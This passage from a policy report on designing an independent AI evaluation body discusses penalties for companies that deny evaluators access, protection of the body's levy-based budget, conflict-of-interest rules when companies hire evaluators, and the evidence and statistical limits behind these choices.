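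**A company refuses access.** The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day for a single violation comes to $365 million a year, which is less than 1% of the largest company's yearly AI spending but about 6% of the smallest's. A daily fine of 0.01% of yearly AI spending would cost the largest company $4.8 million a day and the smallest $600,000. A rich company might still pay to keep something hidden, so a court should also be able to stop it from releasing new models until it gives the evaluator access. Meanwhile, the body would list the company as "not assessed" and publish the requests the company refused.

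**A hostile government cuts the budget.** A minister can't cut the budget alone, as the officials who oversee the American accounting board can, because the law fixes the levy and the minister appoints only one board member. But a hostile majority in the legislature could halve the levy. The full reserve would let the body cut its spending gradually over about 14 months, long enough to finish its current assessments. If the legislature abolished the levy, the body would have to close. No design can prevent this, which is a good reason to keep some evaluators funded by donations. Protecting the budget from ministers also makes it harder to correct the body when it wastes money. An annual public audit of its spending would help.

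**If a company offers an evaluator a job,** she must report the offer and leave the assessment, and another evaluator checks the parts she worked on. She might not report it, so the company must also report everyone it hires from an evaluation organization. If she accepts, she must wait a year before starting. The body could pay her salary during that year so that the rule deters fewer good recruits. Paying six people a year $300,000 each would cost $1.8 million, or 3% of the budget. The money could come from the $6 million a year that the body no longer needs to save.

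### The evidence behind each choice

| Choice | Best evidence | How well it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, flat fees and repeats | A randomised experiment on 473 plants in Gujarat | Strong evidence for the package, but from a different kind of inspection |
| Companies pay but don't choose | Over 15 million vehicle inspections in Chile | Strong evidence that choice does harm, though drivers are not AI companies |
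| One-year waiting periods | Studies of patent examiners and regulators' lawyers | Weak, because the results conflict |
| A levy fixed for five years | The American accounting board and Britain's gambling levy | Analogy, because neither case measures whether critics became bolder |
| Board seats by category | Arithmetic from one vote on plastic conduit | Analogy |
| Public-interest groups that see the evidence | Ayres and Braithwaite's argument | Mostly theory |
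| Deadlines for reports and replies | Suppressed drug studies and the Belfer count | Good evidence of the problem, but not that deadlines solve it |

The size of the reserve is calculated, but the 18 months is a guess. The strongest evidence comes from inspectors who measured smoke, waste water or exhaust. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If two evaluators get different results, the cause may be unreliable tests rather than bias. The body should therefore start by having two evaluators repeat the same tests on the same model, to learn how much honest results vary.

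The body could also test whether the lottery works, but five companies provide little data. Suppose companies chose the evaluators for seven of the year's 15 assessments and a lottery chose the other eight. Repeat assessments might then show that four of the seven were too lenient, but only one of the eight. Even if the lottery made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would appear by chance about 10% of the time. To tell, the body would need several years of results, or results from similar bodies in other countries.
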